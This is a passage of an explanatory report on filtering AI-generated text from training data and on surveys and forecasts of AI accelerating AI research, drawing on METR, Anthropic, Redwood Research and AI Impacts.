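Filtering page by page would remove much of the AI text, but also some human text. Suppose a developer has 1,000 English-only pages, 328 of them with AI text, and removes every page that the main detector flags. At the error rates given above, the developer would lose 236 AI pages and 30 human ones, and the AI share would fall from 33 to about 13 per cent. On bilingual pages, the same detector wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent of the control pages, so filtering would discard more than a quarter of the human text. Visokay and colleagues also found that the false alarms cluster on particular sites. A filter could therefore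 remove certain kinds of human writing altogether and narrow the data in much the same way as model collapse.

SynthSentry instead scores a whole collection of documents before training. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases tail off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. They usually disagree less about AI text. The score is

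s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f contains the three measurements, μ contains their averages in human text, and Σ describes how much they vary, and how closely they vary together, in that text. If the measurements varied independently and each was two standard deviations from its average, s would be √12, or about 3.5. When two measurements are related, including Σ avoids counting the same change twice.

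The score ranked collections by how contaminated they were, even when the AI text came from a family of models that Myakala and colleagues had held out. Legal, medical and programming texts are naturally repetitive, and a simple threshold produced about four times the intended rate of false alarms. Calibrating separately for each field brought the rate close to the target. But the researchers tested only English text and small or openly available generators, and haven't checked whether the method works with a different set of scoring models. They also warn that removing more text than is contaminated can do harm, which is hard to avoid when nobody knows how much is contaminated.

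Xie and Hu mention proposals to filter out AI text by its watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Google adds one, SynthID, to text from Gemini. Thorough rewriting or translation weakens the pattern, and short factual answers and code allow too little variation in wording to create it easily. A company can look for its own watermark, but it may have no way to detect a competitor's, and many models don't watermark their text. Watermarks are therefore more useful for keeping a company's own output out of its training data than for filtering out AI text from the whole web.

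### When human text runs out

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and others at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for differences in quality and repeated training on the same text. They expected leading models to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if datasets kept growing at the same pace. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 5 per cent of the central estimate, so datasets would reach that estimate after a little over four more doublings.

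Running out of human text here means that datasets of it can't keep growing as they did. Developers would still have the old text, along with private data, video and problems with checkable answers. If they made up the shortfall with unchecked text from their own models, they would be closer to the conditions for model collapse. Rephrasing documents lets developers get more out of each one, but it can't supply facts that no document contains.

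### Why outsiders can't fully check

Meta's experiment during the development of Llama 3 shows that a leading model can get worse by training on its own output. Released models' average benchmark scores have kept improving, however, although these averages could hide a smaller loss.

To measure a smaller loss, researchers would need to know how much synthetic data a model trained on, where it came from and how the company filtered it. Companies rarely publish this for their leading models. Researchers would also need a comparison model trained only on human data, which nobody outside the company can afford to build. Researchers can test successive models on rare facts without the company's help, but a falling score could have other causes, such as a smaller model or a change in fine-tuning.

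Released models are also a biased sample. If a company noticed damage during training and discarded the model, outsiders would see only a later release, even though the company had lost months of work on the failed run.

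## Surveys and forecasts of a hard takeoff

AI companies keep most of their records private, so much of the debate about takeoff relies on researchers' accounts of their own work and their forecasts. Technical workers typically say that AI makes them 1.4 to 4 times as productive, but people have overestimated its help before, and making every researcher faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Forecasts differ by decades, and the disagreement is mostly about computing power, diminishing returns and research judgement. Only a minority of the researchers interviewed pointed to training data as a limit.

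### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers, academics and PhD students. It asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. For example, making an interactive chart in an hour with AI instead of a week by hand is a large gain in speed, but a small gain in value if nobody would have spent a week on it.

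METR asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2, compared with 3 for speed. On one of the three questions, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times a year later, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. That is a rise of 54 per cent in the first year and 25 per cent in the second, so these workers did not expect the gain to accelerate.

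Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part in its survey. METR's employees gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew about the trial in which developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

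Other comparisons of perceived and measured gains show a similar pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reports that the follow-up trial measured a speed-up of 6 per cent, while the developers reported much larger ones, though METR distrusts the trial's results. METR (2026) also estimated from transcripts how much time seven of its staff saved on tasks they did with Claude Code. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain because people don't use the tool for everything.

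### Anthropic's fourfold figure

The best-known estimate comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Technical staff compared their productivity with the model to their productivity without any AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". METR says the figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people.

The same document gives reasons for caution. In a separate survey of 18 people, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Early users also claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had carried out a person's plan.

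Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how it ran the poll. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, prefers a stricter question: how much faster would employees have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing AI? Its own guess, with low confidence, is about 1.55 times. It converts this number, L, into the pace of AI progress with the formula

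pace = ⅔ × L^a + ⅓

Here a is the weight of labour relative to experimental compute. Redwood attributes two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster employees don't speed up. Its best guess for a is 0.55, but it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Weight of labour (a) | Pace if L = 1.55 | Pace if L = 4 | L needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
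| 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it observed. In Redwood's formula, this corresponds to a weight of about 0.25, slightly below the range Redwood finds plausible. According to Redwood, a model from the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, would require about an eightfold gain. These differences matter because Anthropic uses a doubled pace as a warning threshold.

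Redwood's median estimate was that AI able to automate coding was four years away and AI equal to people at AI research was five years away. If Redwood became convinced that the fourfold gain was real by its strict definition, it would cut these estimates to about 1.3 and 2.5 years.

### Interviews with AI researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but 16 of the interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

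Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from today's systems to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers know more about unreleased systems, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have to impress investors. Academics described pressure in the other direction, because criticism earns respect at universities and talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation.

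Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. One company researcher saw no limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Fifteen people distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical in their data. This resembles the loss of tails in model collapse, but the student meant models' ability to judge ideas, which could be poor even if they trained only on human text.

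Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some participants through personal networks, so the interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

### Surveys and expert panels

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed a much larger group of AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, based on 1,580 responses to a December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The forecast date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098.

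The two questions seem to describe nearly the same achievement, so a 56-year gap suggests that the wording affects the answers more than any evidence does. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. It also thinks that researchers at leading AI companies were underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it sampled.

These dates are estimates of when AI might reach human level, and they don't indicate how fast it would advance afterwards. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked about an intelligence explosion, giving each participant one of three related questions. One version presented the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further progress, with dramatic results in under five years. Respondents could agree with this and still reject a hard takeoff, because five years is far longer than a few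 months. The argument also applies only after AI has taken over research, so agreeing with it doesn't imply that AI will take over research soon.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes its April and May 2026 survey, which asked when a scenario of rapid AI progress might arrive and how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years.

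In 2025 the panel had already considered a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23 per cent chance. After a critic objected, the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert thought 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" as the closest description of AI in 2030. That figure isn't a probability, since an expert who was certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" would have given almost the same answer.

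More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. This shows how worried they are, but it isn't a forecast that a takeoff is likely, because even a small chance of disaster can be a reason to favour a slowdown.

### The September 2026 paper

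*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent joint statement. Its 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They don't predict an explosion, but think the evidence is strong enough to prepare for one. They think productivity gains are still below the threshold for an explosion, though the gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

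In some tentative extrapolations, AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. These depend on METR's time horizons continuing to double about every three months. If the doubling time returned to the earlier seven months, the same growth would take more than twice as long.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r, the returns to research, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI, although the 90 per cent ranges for two of the fields extend below 1. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

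That calculation sets λ, the exponent for research labour, at 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. Duplicated effort normally keeps λ at or below 1. With the same ratio r, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years if λ were 1, and about three years if it were 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden used. The acceleration would still be very large, but society would have twice as long to respond.

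Chan and colleagues treat data as a possible bottleneck because it may run short, rather than because models' output would degrade it. They expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Quick tests can make up for this in programming, mathematics and AI research, but in biology AI systems may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

The paper recommends that governments first find out what is happening inside the companies, and that they consider requiring reports on automated research, including the spending figures that Cunningham and colleagues found missing. Outside auditors could check these reports or test systems before a company uses them internally. The paper also recommends that governments develop ways to slow or pause automated research, for example by limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. It warns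 that a government could abuse such powers to hold back every company except a favourite. Because an explosion would outpace normal lawmaking, it calls for preparing emergency plans and safeguards against governments' misuse of AI in advance.

### Why others expect slower progress

Many sceptics agree that AI will speed up AI research but expect the effect to be modest. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts with an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that each leading company makes its algorithms about four times as efficient every year. It suggests that adding many automated researchers might raise the yearly gain only to 4.8-fold or eightfold if people have already been finding most of the practical improvements. With ten times as many researchers, the gain could conceivably reach 40-fold, but the essay describes this as unlikely.

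Counting doublings makes these figures easier to compare with the growth models. A fourfold gain is two doublings a year, a 4.8-fold gain is about 2.3, an eightfold gain is three, and a 40-fold gain is about 5.3. Even with a 40-fold gain, algorithms would improve less than three times as fast as they do now. Ten times the current pace would require 20 doublings a year, or a gain of about a million-fold.

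*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that somebody has to pay for the computing power. Companies can fund larger training runs for a while with investors' money, but eventually they need customers, and customers adopt new technology slowly. The essay also suggests that current AI is probably better at exploiting an existing approach, especially where feedback is quick and clear, than at inventing a new one. It predicts that people and AI will make the next conceptual advances together.

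Some of this scepticism is about how fast the economy would change, rather than how fast AI would improve. Slow adoption, regulation and construction could keep the economy from changing quickly even if AI inside a company went from human level to far beyond it in months. These obstacles prevent a hard takeoff only if the company needs revenue or real-world data before it can build the next model. The arguments about research judgement and diminishing returns apply more directly to a hard takeoff.

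People disagree more about computing power than about any other input. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models. Optimists expect that many AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of chips for experiments, while sceptics expect them to be left waiting for chips as managers argue over how to allocate them.

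### How earlier forecasts have fared

Researchers have repeatedly moved their forecasts of human-level AI closer. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, they gave machines a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The forecast for automating every occupation moved even further, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and then 2098. Revisions this large suggest that the earlier answers were too cautious or poorly thought out, although the later forecasts aren't necessarily better.

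Some narrower milestones arrived early. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 2,778 researchers collectively gave AI at least a 50 per cent chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. Agents were doing comparable work by the spring of 2026. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues in 2025 thought the length of task AI could handle might have to double five more times to reach 40 hours. Within about eight months it had doubled more than three times, according to METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview.

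Company leaders have made the opposite mistake, predicting progress too early. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. About three months after that deadline, 17 of the 18 people in Anthropic's survey didn't think the company's best model could replace a junior researcher. Amodei's forecast of AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027" has until the end of 2027 to come true.

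These results test forecasts of what AI can do by a certain date. Forecasts of acceleration have hardly been tested, because few people stated them precisely enough. METR wants to survey the same technical workers again, which would show whether the gain they report in March 2027 is closer to the 2.5 times they predicted or well above it.
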